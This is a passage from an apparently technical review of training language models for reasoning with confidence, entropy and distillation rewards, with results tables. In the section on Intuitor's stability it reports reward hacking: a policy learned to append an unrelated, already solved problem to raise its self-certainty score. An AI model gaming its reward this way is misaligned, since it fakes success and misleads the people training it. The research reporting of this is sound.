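A verifier doesn't stop the teacher from discouraging checks, either. In a successful rollout that checks both roots, the verifier's advantage raises the probability of the tokens in the check, while the teacher lowers it. The net effect depends on β, so reducing β late in training may let the student relearn to check its work.

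## Can a model's own confidence serve as the reward?

Self-distillation doesn't need a stronger teacher, but it still needs a worked solution, an error message or some other text that the student doesn't see. Confidence rewards need only the questions. The model answers each question several times, the training software uses the next-token probabilities to calculate the model's confidence in each answer, and the optimiser makes the most confident answers more likely. This can raise accuracy for a while if those answers are usually right, but it can't correct an answer that the model is confidently wrong about, and accuracy often collapses in long runs.

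### Three measures of confidence

In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in a rollout and pₜ is the next-token distribution at token t.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward low entropy. Their method, RENT, gives a rollout the score

r = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ).

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward self-certainty, which is the distance of each distribution from U, the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Their method, Intuitor, uses

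r = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U‖pₜ).

A third reward is the log-probability of the whole rollout,

r = Σₜ ln π(yₜ | prefix),

which some methods divide by T.

Entropy and self-certainty use the whole distribution at every token, while log-probability uses only the token that the model wrote. All three produce a number at each token, but the software adds or averages these numbers into one score per rollout. RENT and Intuitor pass that score to GRPO, which gives every token in the rollout the same advantage. Both methods therefore change what the reward measures but don't help locate a mistake within the rollout. The scores nearly always differ within a group, unlike a verifier's 0 or 1, so even a group of wrong answers produces an update.

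Self-certainty is the forward KL divergence with the uniform distribution in place of the teacher's. It therefore has no upper limit as the model grows more confident, whereas entropy can't fall below zero.

Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends mostly on tokens that the model would almost never generate. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. One distribution gives a single token probability 0.9, another gives ten tokens 0.09 each, and both spread the last 0.1 equally over the remaining tokens. The entropy is 1.5 nats in the first case and 3.5 in the second, but the self-certainty is 2.3 in both. A model can therefore score well on self-certainty while its probability is split among several plausible tokens.

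### Scoring the reasoning with a known answer

A related reward also uses the model's probabilities, but measures them on a reference answer a* that someone supplied with the question:

r = ln π(a* | prompt and reasoning).

The software takes the reasoning from a rollout, appends the reference answer, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. For 3 + 4 × 2, suppose the model gives "11" a probability of 0.9 after "4 × 2 = 8, 3 + 8 =" and 0.01 after "3 + 4 = 7, 7 × 2 =". The rewards are −0.11 and −4.61. After the second line of reasoning, the model might give "14" a probability of 0.95, so a confidence reward would treat that wrong answer as a success.

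If the answer key had 14 instead of 11, the reference-answer reward would favour the other line of reasoning, whereas every confidence reward would stay the same. The key gives the reference-answer reward information from outside the model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes between rewards that come from the model's own distribution and rewards that use an available target. The target can be ordinary text instead of a labelled answer. A method called RLP has the model reason before predicting the next token of such text, and rewards the reasoning by how much it improves the prediction.

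A reference-answer reward can also rank several failed attempts by how close they came to making the right answer likely. But it needs a trusted answer or text for every prompt, a requirement that confidence rewards are meant to avoid.

### The evidence for improvement

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested RENT on six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracies they reported, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH500 and the AMC and AIME competitions) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The format reward depends only on whether the answer is in the required form. Majority voting gives a reward of 1 to rollouts that reach the group's most common answer and 0 to the rest.

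| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| Format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| Random 0 or 1 | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 |
| Majority voting | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 |
| Negative entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

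RENT raised the average by 7.5 points. The format reward and the random reward each raised it by about 2.5 points, so roughly a third of the gain required no measure of confidence. RENT's lead over majority voting comes from the 30 AIME problems. Without them, voting has a slightly higher average.

RENT trained on the test questions, without their answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K. This is legitimate for a method meant to adapt a model to the questions at hand, but it makes the results weak evidence of a general improvement in reasoning. On GSM8K, where the training and test questions were separate, RENT scored below the format reward on three of the six models.

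Zhao and colleagues trained on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested on separate ones, as well as on two programming benchmarks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Intuitor | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor came within two to four points of GRPO in mathematics and did better on code, which neither method trained on. With larger models, it matched GRPO on MATH500 at 7 billion parameters and beat it by about a point at 14 billion. Its lead on LiveCodeBench disappeared at 7 billion and was under half a point at 14 billion, although it still led by about four points on CRUXEval. Intuitor also improved Llama and OLMo models, so the effect isn't confined to the Qwen family.

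The largest gain is weak evidence of better reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but the original model mostly produced repetitive nonsense when given a chat prompt, and training taught it to write a readable answer.

Intuitor's progress in mathematics was also brief. After 10 updates, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% on MATH500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, compared with 59.6% and 75.8% for GRPO. By the end of training, GRPO's scores had risen on both tests, while Intuitor's had fallen slightly. This would fit with confidence training quickly bringing out abilities the model already has but not adding new ones.

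### Why the reward can work

Language models are often overconfident, but their confidence can still serve as a reward as long as right answers to a question score higher than wrong answers to the same question. GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt and subtracts their average score, so overconfidence that is equal across those rollouts cancels out.

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, uses the term within-question discrimination for a confidence measure's ability to tell right from wrong answers to a single question. The survey describes research in which measures that matched average accuracy well were often poor at this. So a measure can be well calibrated but not useful for training, or the reverse.

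The link between confidence and accuracy also varies along a rollout. Prabhudesai and colleagues found the strongest correlation in the last few tokens of a response and a much weaker one near the start. Confidence in the final answer's tokens alone was a poor predictor of accuracy, possibly because the preceding text already makes the answer predictable, even if it is wrong. RENT nevertheless averages confidence over all tokens.

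### Sharpening

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty shows what a confidence reward does to a model's answers. For a reward r and a starting model π₀, that policy is proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). If the reward is the starting model's own log-probability and β = 1, then

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) exp(ln π₀(y)) / Z = π₀(y)² / Z.

Training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives a wrong one a probability of 0.6. The new probability is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. A second round, starting from the new model, raises it to 0.84, and a third to 0.96. If the answer at 0.6 had been right, it would have gained just as much, because the calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

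Sharpening can also raise accuracy without adding knowledge. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model gives the more likely one a probability of 0.6. If that answer is right on 70% of questions, accuracy starts at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. Complete sharpening makes the model always choose the more likely answer, which raises accuracy to 70%. But the model then always fails the remaining 30% of questions, which it used to answer correctly 40% of the time. If the more likely answer were right on only 30% of questions, sharpening would lower accuracy from 46% to 30%.

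The example treats each answer as a single rollout, but in practice many rollouts can lead to the same answer. The log-probability reward favours the most probable rollout rather than the most common answer. Suppose ten different solutions, each with probability 0.06, reach the right answer, and one with probability 0.4 reaches a wrong answer. Squaring the rollout probabilities reduces the right answer's share from 60% to 18%, whereas majority voting would increase it.

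The squaring calculation holds the reward fixed during each round. If the reward instead changes with the policy, a KL penalty with β = 1 doesn't slow the process down. The objective is then the average of ln π minus KL(π‖π₀), which equals the average of ln π₀. The policy maximises this by always writing the starting model's most probable response.

### One formula for the whole family

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that most confidence rewards are versions of one expression. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Each takes the cross-entropy between some fixed or chosen distribution q and the model's distribution p,

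H(q, p) = −Σ q(v) ln p(v),

averages it over tokens or computes it once over final answers, gives it a plus or minus sign, and passes it through an increasing function.

| Reward | Distribution q | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Uniform over the vocabulary | + |
| Negative entropy | The model's own distribution | − |
| Log-probability | All weight on the token written | − |
| Majority voting | All weight on the rollout's final answer | − |

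With a plus sign, the reward rises as the model's predictions move away from a flat distribution. With a minus sign, it rises as they move towards a concentrated one, so both favour more concentrated predictions. For majority voting, He and colleagues prove that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1 if the majority never changes and every update makes progress. When they trained on four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts each, the majority answer's share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

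He and colleagues offer only a proof sketch for the other rewards with a minus sign. The sketch assumes that a more probable rollout always earns a higher reward, which is true of log-probability. It is not true of self-certainty, because an improbable rollout can pass through prefixes where the model's distributions are far from uniform. They acknowledge that self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

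They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with the length-averaged log-probability as the reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model grew more confident in its original answer.

### How training collapses

In longer runs, accuracy often falls much further than sharpening alone would explain. With sharpening alone, accuracy would level off once the model always gave its most probable answers.

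He and colleagues compared five rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with separately tuned settings for each reward. Under majority voting, accuracy on three competition sets at first matched or exceeded that of training with correct answers. Later the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The other rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What happened |
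|---|---|
| Probability of the whole rollout | Answers became too short |
| Length-averaged log-probability | Repetitive text |
| Negative entropy | Repetitive text |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, no collapse in one pass through the data |
| Majority voting | Slow decline, no collapse in one pass through the data |

The first three failures follow from the formulas. Multiplying probabilities penalises every extra token, so shorter answers score higher. Averaging removes that penalty but rewards padding with highly predictable text, such as a phrase the model has already repeated several times. Negative entropy also rewards predictable text. The entropy at a position does not depend on which token the model draws there, so a token can raise the score only by making later tokens easier to predict.

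Changing the settings mostly affected when the collapse happened. With majority voting, training collapsed within 180 steps at 32 rollouts per question and within 220 at 16, but lasted a full pass through the data at 8 or fewer. More rollouts make the vote more reliable, but they also strengthen the push towards the majority answer. A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. With the most stable combination of settings, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

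The theorem about majority voting doesn't explain this end state. He and colleagues track reward accuracy, the share of rollouts on which the voting reward agrees with the true one, and define collapse as the point where it drops below 1%. At that point almost every rollout agrees with the majority and is wrong. If training had only sharpened the model's initial majority answers, the model would still be right wherever those answers were right, so the majority must have changed on many problems. The proof assumes the majority doesn't change and treats each problem separately, but in a real network every update changes weights that all problems share.

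### What predicts collapse

Whether training collapses depends heavily on the number of problems. He et al. trained a model with majority voting for 600 updates on subsets of different sizes. It stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They argue that a small set changes the model's behaviour on those problems without moving the whole policy far. Consistent with this, the KL divergence from the starting model was about half as large with 32 problems as with 512.

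Another experiment trained the model on 32 problems for which its initial majority answer was almost always wrong. The model settled on these wrong answers, yet its scores on two sets of competition problems improved. The gain can't have come from learning the right answers to the training problems. Some of it may come from more consistent formatting, or from sharpening that carries over to problems where the model already favors the right answer.

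RENT's successful runs on AIME and AMC used 30 and 83 questions, respectively, which is within the range where training with majority voting stayed stable. These runs are better evidence for adapting a model to a small set of questions than for using confidence as a reward in large-scale training.

The starting model also matters. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. Higher initial entropy didn't protect a model, since the two that collapsed had started with more entropy than their fine-tuned versions. Larger size didn't either, since Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer than Qwen3-4B-Base.

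He and colleagues attribute the differences to how well each model's initial confidence matches correctness. They propose using the collapse step to choose models for ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training with correct answers, and the collapse step predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs. It requires correct answers to compute reward accuracy, which defines the collapse step. Only the test's training does without them, although the paper describes the whole test that way.

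A model's check of its own answer can sometimes be a more useful reward than its confidence in that answer. He et al. had models combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, then judge the result with a separate checking prompt. Reward accuracy dipped at around step 200 and recovered, while true accuracy kept rising. Finding such an expression requires a search, but checking one requires only arithmetic, so the check can detect errors that the model made confidently. The smaller base model still depended on the prompt's wording and succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

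### Did Intuitor's stability last?

Zhao and colleagues had argued that self-certainty avoids collapse if training uses it only to compare rollouts in a group, as Intuitor does. They compared Intuitor with optimising self-certainty directly, where each update pushed the next-token distributions away from uniform. Direct optimisation raised accuracy briefly before it collapsed, while Intuitor stayed stable and reached higher accuracy.

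The direct method can raise the score at every token without changing which answers the model prefers. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which cancels any equal rise across rollouts, so the update favours a rollout only if it scores above that average. This removes the easiest way to inflate the score, but a model can still learn to write text that it is confident in for the wrong reasons.

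The choice of model that computes the score also matters. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model, the policy learned around step 100 to append an unrelated, already solved problem to its answers, which raised the reward but ruined accuracy. Scoring with the current policy prevented this in their runs.

But those runs were short. The 3-billion-parameter model trained for 58 updates, or one pass through the data, and the larger models trained for 117. Even so, the original settings caused the 7-billion-parameter model to start solving unrelated problems, and the researchers had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more rollouts.

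In the later experiments by He and colleagues, which lasted about 250 steps per pass, self-certainty was among the slowest rewards to degrade and didn't collapse within one pass. It was also unusually insensitive to the number of rollouts and the size of each update, but it brought little improvement. The run that collapsed at 1,000 steps used majority voting, so it doesn't show that self-certainty fails at the same point. The paper's claim that every such reward eventually collapses is therefore less well supported for self-certainty than for the others.

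Confidence may be more useful as a warm-up for training with a verifier than as a replacement for it. Zhao and colleagues found that averaging Intuitor's advantage with GRPO's gave 63.2% on MATH500, slightly below GRPO alone. One pass of Intuitor followed by one pass of GRPO reached 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes of GRPO. The difference is only 14 of 500 problems, on one model, but this order would make sense if confidence training makes the answers coherent and the verifier then determines which ones to reinforce.

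## Can uncertainty show which tokens the final reward should change?

RENT makes low entropy the goal of training. Other methods use entropy or probability only to weight the verifier's reward. They are based on the assumption that most tokens in a long answer follow almost automatically from the text before them, and that success depends on a few real choices. Weighting uncertain tokens more heavily tends to raise accuracy, usually by a few points. But uncertainty is an imperfect guide to which tokens matter, and part of the gain seems to come from keeping the policy's answers varied during training.

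### Training on a fifth of the tokens

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B answer competition mathematics problems and computed the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672 nats.

They then averaged the entropy for each token that occurred more than 100 times. The highest averages belonged to words that connect or redirect reasoning, such as "however", "because", "thus" and "wait", and to words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "define". The lowest belonged to word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The researchers call the uncertain tokens forks, because different choices there lead to different lines of reasoning.

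To test this, they changed the sampling temperature separately for tokens above the 0.672 threshold (the forks) and tokens below it. Lowering it at the forks reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense, and did far more harm than raising it at the forks.

The training method gives a weight of 1 to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch and 0 to the rest. The baseline is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks.

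| Starting model | All tokens | Top 20% only | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | +37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | +61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | +24% |

The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME problems, where the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse than training on all of them.

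Leaving out most tokens does little harm because GRPO hardly changes low-entropy tokens anyway. If only two tokens are possible, an entropy of 0.01 means that the more likely one has a probability of about 0.999, so its gradient is close to zero. This doesn't explain why the restriction helps. Wang and colleagues suggest that it preserves exploration, since average entropy stayed higher when they trained on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy than when they used the top 10%, the top 50% or all tokens.

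The gain at 8 billion parameters is small. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) later reported similarly small gains, 0.5 to 1.4 points over DAPO, from applying the same restriction to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The evidence that larger models gain more comes from three models in one family, and it may not extend to others. For Qwen2.5-32B, *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists 32.5% on AIME24 with the restricted update and 38.3% with DAPO. The first figure comes from another paper, so differences in training could explain the gap. Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, and the restricted update scored higher, but they call this result less convincing because both versions scored so low.

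### A bonus for uncertain tokens

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, keep every token in the update and change the advantage to

A + min(αH, |A|/κ).

H is the entropy at the token, α sets the size of the bonus, and the second term caps the bonus at a fraction of the original advantage. With GRPO, α = 0.4 and κ = 2.

In the group of four rollouts for 3 + 4 × 2, every token in a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. At a token with an entropy of 1.5, the bonus αH would be 0.6, but it is capped at 0.29, so the advantage becomes −0.29. Uncertain tokens in wrong answers therefore get half the usual penalty. At a token with the same entropy in the right answer, the cap is 0.87, so the full bonus applies and the advantage rises from +1.73 to +2.33. The bonus can never turn a penalty into a reward, because κ is greater than 1.

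Entropy regularisation, an older technique, adds the entropy H to the training objective, which directly pushes the distribution to spread out. Cheng and colleagues treat H as a constant, so their bonus only changes how strongly the update acts on the token the model wrote.

The bonus changes the average update only because it is capped. Without the cap, it would depend only on the prefix and so act like a baseline. In the example, the capped bonus is 0.60 in the right answer and 0.29 in a wrong one, so the average update favours right answers more strongly at uncertain positions.

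On four mathematics benchmarks, the bonus raised single-attempt accuracy over GRPO by an average of 1.8 points for both Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematics-specialised version. It also raised pass@k in most cases. Qwen2.5-7B's pass@16 on MATH500, for example, rose from 65.4% to 74.0%. But the model had scored 88.8% before reinforcement learning, so the bonus recovered only part of the variety that training had removed.

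The method is meant to encourage exploration, but after 2,000 steps the policy's average entropy was lower with the bonus (0.17) than without it (0.34). The answers still became longer, with more connecting words and more sentences about checking. Cheng and colleagues interpret the lower entropy as growing confidence in those useful steps.

### How an update changes entropy

Luo and colleagues work out how a small training step changes the entropy at one position. Let p be the probability of the token that the model wrote there, and A its advantage. Entropy then changes at the rate −A Φ(p), with

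Φ(p) = p(ln p + H) − Σ p(v)² [ln p(v) + H],

where the sum covers all tokens v. The formula treats each position separately and ignores the limits that PPO-style methods place on large updates.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80. These are the rates of change for an advantage of +1 or −1:

| Probability of the token written | In a right answer (+1) | In a wrong answer (−1) |
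|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.14 | +0.14 |
| 0.2 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.1 | +0.32 | −0.32 |

Reinforcing a likely token lowers the distribution's entropy, and reinforcing an unlikely one raises it. Penalties have the opposite effects. For example, penalising an unlikely token lowers entropy because most of its lost probability goes to tokens that were already likely.

Entropy usually falls during training with a verifier, sometimes almost to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. Luo and colleagues attribute this partly to the model writing likely tokens more often, but they prove that frequency alone can't cause a net fall. In the example, the model writes the likely token 70% of the time, but each unlikely token has a larger effect, and these effects cancel exactly if every token has the same advantage. Entropy falls when likely tokens also have higher advantages on average, as they do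 when the model's most likely tokens tend to be right.

The fall in entropy then leads to further falls. As the distribution narrows, the model writes fewer unlikely tokens, so it has fewer chances to reinforce them when they work. The rollouts in a group also become more alike, so more groups have the same reward for every rollout and produce no update. In a 5,000-step run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the entropy of Luo and colleagues' GRPO baseline approached zero within the first 1,000 steps, and its accuracy on AIME problems peaked at about the same time.

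DAPO slows the collapse in entropy by loosening the limit on how fast unlikely tokens can gain probability. When Cheng and colleagues removed this looser limit from their GRPO baseline, entropy fell to 0.03.

Tang and colleagues had already tested the same four combinations of token probability and answer correctness. They multiplied the advantages of the most or least probable 20% of tokens by 5 or by 0.2, separately for right and wrong answers. Giving more weight to likely tokens in right answers or unlikely tokens in wrong ones made entropy fall faster. Giving more weight to the other two combinations raised entropy or slowed its decline.

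They also weighted tokens by entropy instead of probability. Giving more weight to uncertain positions in correct answers made entropy fall faster, which fits the low final entropy that Cheng and colleagues saw with their bonus. At an uncertain position, the model may still write its most likely token, and reinforcing that token makes the position less uncertain. The token's probability shows whether the model made a common or rare choice, which entropy can't show.

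### Keeping unlikely tokens that worked

STARE, a method proposed by Luo and colleagues, finds the 10% of tokens with the lowest probability in a batch's correct answers and multiplies their advantages by 1.1. It does this only while the batch's average entropy is below 0.3. Otherwise, training is the same as in ordinary GRPO.

Such a small multiplier can work because the effects that raise and lower entropy nearly cancel in a large batch. Without the entropy threshold, even a multiplier of 1.01 slowed the decline in entropy, while 1.05 made entropy grow steadily and 2.0 made it diverge. With the threshold, any value from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy near the target.

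STARE beat the GRPO baseline by 3.4 to 5.9 points across six mathematics benchmarks, on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the 5,000-step run, its accuracy kept rising long after the baseline's had stopped, so the size of the advantage depends partly on how long training lasts.

The ablations suggest that preventing entropy collapse matters more than choosing one particular group of tokens. Luo and colleagues tried eight versions of the method, which strengthened the updates that raise entropy, weakened those that lower it, or did both. All eight, including some that changed the weights only in wrong answers, scored between 39.6% and 44.2% on AIME24, compared with 37.1% for the baseline. The default version, which strengthens the updates on unlikely tokens in right answers, scored highest, so the choice of tokens still made some difference.

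A3PO, a method from Tang and colleagues, gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in right answers and to likely tokens in wrong ones, then gradually reduces that weight during training. Its average score on five benchmarks was 3.3 to 4.6 points higher than DAPO's across their three models. Keeping the extra weight for too long could make performance collapse.

High entropy isn't a sufficient goal, either. When Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on its wrong answers, the updates kept moving probability away from likely tokens until the model produced garbled text. Training the same model only on right answers taught it to guess instead of reasoning step by step.

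### Does uncertain mean important?

A model can be uncertain about a choice that makes no difference. At the start of a sentence, it might give "so", "thus" and "therefore" a probability of one third each, which is an entropy of 1.10. That is high enough to put the token in Wang and colleagues' top 20%, though all three words may lead to the same calculation.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, make this objection and propose measuring a token's influence on the final answer. Their method works as follows:

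1. The software records the model's probabilities for the final answer after the full reasoning.
2. It replaces one token of the reasoning with a meaningless filler and computes those probabilities again.
3. The KL divergence between the two results is the token's importance.
4. Tokens of low importance get a smaller share of the rollout's advantage and tokens of high importance a larger one, while the average weight stays at one.

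This requires an extra pass through the model for every token. A version that needs less compute adds a little random noise to the model's internal representation of all the tokens and uses a single gradient calculation to estimate how much each token affects the answer.

The researchers compared both versions with GRPO, random weights, and Cheng and colleagues' entropy bonus. The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks. For the two larger models, the averages combine single-attempt accuracy and pass@32.

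| Token weights | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 47.8 | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| Random | 47.8 | 51.1 | 56.8 |
| Entropy bonus | 48.9 | 52.5 | 57.9 |
| Influence, from noise | 49.2 | 53.2 | 59.2 |
| Influence, from replacing tokens | 49.7 | 53.7 | 59.5 |

Random weights brought no improvement, so uneven weighting alone isn't enough. The entropy bonus gave between a quarter and three-fifths of the gain from measuring influence directly. Entropy therefore carries some useful information, but the differences are small, and the experiments limited answers to 1,024 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models write.

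Li and colleagues also checked the importance scores against a more direct test. In correct answers, they replaced a token with the model's second choice, had the model rewrite everything after it, and recorded whether the answer became wrong. Both influence measures found more of the tokens whose replacement made the answer wrong than entropy did, whatever share of the top-ranked tokens the researchers examined.

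That test is strong evidence against treating uncertainty as importance, but it doesn't show that training should focus on every decisive token. Suppose the model writes "8" after "4 × 2 =" with probability 0.999. Forcing a different digit could ruin the answer, but the model almost never makes that mistake, so training has little to improve there. A token is useful to train on only when the model has a reasonable chance of choosing a different one and that choice would affect the answer.

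Measuring a token's influence with the rest of the text fixed can also miss the source of a mistake. In rollout D, the model writes "4 × 2 = 6" and then "3 + 6 = 9". Replacing the first "6" may hardly change the final answer, because "3 + 6 = 9" is still in the text. The wrong multiplication would then seem unimportant, even though everything after it depends on it.

### Early and late choices

The position of an uncertain token also matters. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, found that entropy is highest near the beginning and end of an answer. They replaced uncertain tokens with the most probable alternative and had the model complete each version 32 times. Changes in the first fifth of an answer strongly affected accuracy, while changes in the last fifth barely did.

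Deng and colleagues increased the size of the advantage, positive or negative, for tokens near one end of the answer. Emphasising late tokens led to higher accuracy than emphasising early ones or treating all positions alike, even though early tokens had seemed the better choice. It also produced longer answers, averaging 1,146 tokens compared with 904 for early emphasis. The researchers suggest that this extra reasoning explains the improvement.

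The final version of the method applied a small late-token bonus for 100 steps after accuracy had begun to level off. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.2% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.6% to 53.7% for the mathematics version, although each model scored lower than GRPO on one of the two AIME sets. Still, the result shows that how much a token can change the outcome doesn't by itself determine how useful it is to train on.

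Deng and colleagues' other method gives more weight to whole answers that the model found likely. It scored slightly higher than the position bonus on both models, at 46.0% and 54.2%. Within an answer, most of the learning at this stage still happened at uncertain tokens, so the most useful examples seem to be uncertain steps in otherwise familiar reasoning.

### When lower entropy is a good sign

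For agents that call tools, a fall in entropy can be evidence that an action helped. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared average entropy in the reasoning before and after each tool call, and used another language model to judge whether the call was useful. For a version of Qwen3-8B, entropy fell by 0.025 after useful calls and rose by 0.019 after poor ones. The pattern was less consistent for a Llama model, whose entropy hardly changed after useful searches.

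They built two rewards on this observation. Both start from a score F for how well the final answer matches a reference:

- The sparse reward is F × m/n, where n is the number of tool calls and m the number after which entropy fell. It applies to every token in the rollout.
- The dense reward for one call is F × (1 + α) if entropy fell and F otherwise. It applies to the reasoning just before that call.

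The dense reward assigns credit more precisely, but both rewards also change the goal of training. Two equally correct answers can earn different rewards if their tool calls had different effects on entropy. A completely wrong answer still earns nothing, even if a misleading search result made the model confident in that answer.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent and tool calls per question, over two mathematics and three question-answering benchmarks.

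| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Calls | Llama3.1-8B accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 38.9 | 1.97 | 36.4 | 2.02 |
| Sparse entropy reward | 37.8 | 1.64 | 36.4 | 1.66 |
| Dense entropy reward | 42.4 | 3.99 | 39.0 | 3.60 |

The sparse reward cut tool calls by 17 to 18% compared with GRPO. The paper reports a 72% reduction, but its comparison includes models without reinforcement learning, and it divides the difference by the new method's number of calls instead of the baselines' number. Dividing by the baselines' number, as is usual, gives reductions of 35% for Qwen and 48% for Llama. The dense reward gained 3.5 and 2.6 points over GRPO, but with about twice as many calls, so some of the improvement may come from using the tools more.

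Luo and colleagues also trained a tool-using model, but only on mathematics and using STARE, which pushes entropy up when it falls too low. Average accuracy rose from 53.9% to 59.4%. The two approaches are compatible because STARE keeps alternatives available while the model chooses what to write, and the tool rewards favour calls whose results leave the model less uncertain afterwards.

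## Does per-token feedback train better than a single final reward?

When a capable teacher already exists, training a student on its per-token scores can reach a given accuracy with about a tenth of the computation needed with a final reward. Without a teacher, the evidence is much less favourable. In a study of 1,668 training runs, none of the dense rewards tested clearly beat plain GRPO at equal training time. These results are compatible because they concern different signals and account for computing resources differently.

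### What a fair comparison holds equal

Researchers can compare two methods at the same number of updates, the same number of generated tokens or the same GPU time, and the ranking can change with the choice. Comparing at equal updates measures how much a model learns per step, but one step may take ten times as much compute as another. Counting generated tokens includes any extra text generated to compute scores, but it ignores differences in compute per token. A token in the training data needs a forward and a backward pass, whereas a token used only to score a rollout needs no backward pass. The count also misses a teacher's pass over a finished rollout, which takes GPU time without generating any tokens.

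The cost of the teacher is the hardest to assign, because a company can treat it as free if it already has a large model, but not if it trains one for the purpose.

A fair test also needs a well-tuned baseline. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubled the learning rate of plain GRPO on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rose by 1.9 points. Cheng and colleagues' entropy bonus added 1.8 points on other models, so a gain of that size could come from comparing against a poorly tuned baseline. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, doubling the learning rate lowered accuracy by about three points, so a learning rate that suits one model may not suit another.

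### The savings from distillation

The best-known figures come from the Qwen3 report. Alibaba's engineers took a student that had already learned from teacher-written text, and continued its training in two ways:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Unreported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
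| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning took about 1,400 GPU hours for each point gained on AIME 2024, and distillation took about 93. (A higher average doesn't show that the student can solve problems that were previously out of its reach, since it may only solve familiar ones more reliably.)

The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher. Distillation saved 16,120 hours on this student, so a teacher trained only for this purpose would be worthwhile only if its training took less time than that. If a teacher took 50,000 hours to train, it would take four students with the same savings to make up for that time. Alibaba used its large models to train six smaller ones and wanted the large models anyway, so it is reasonable to leave out their training time in this case.

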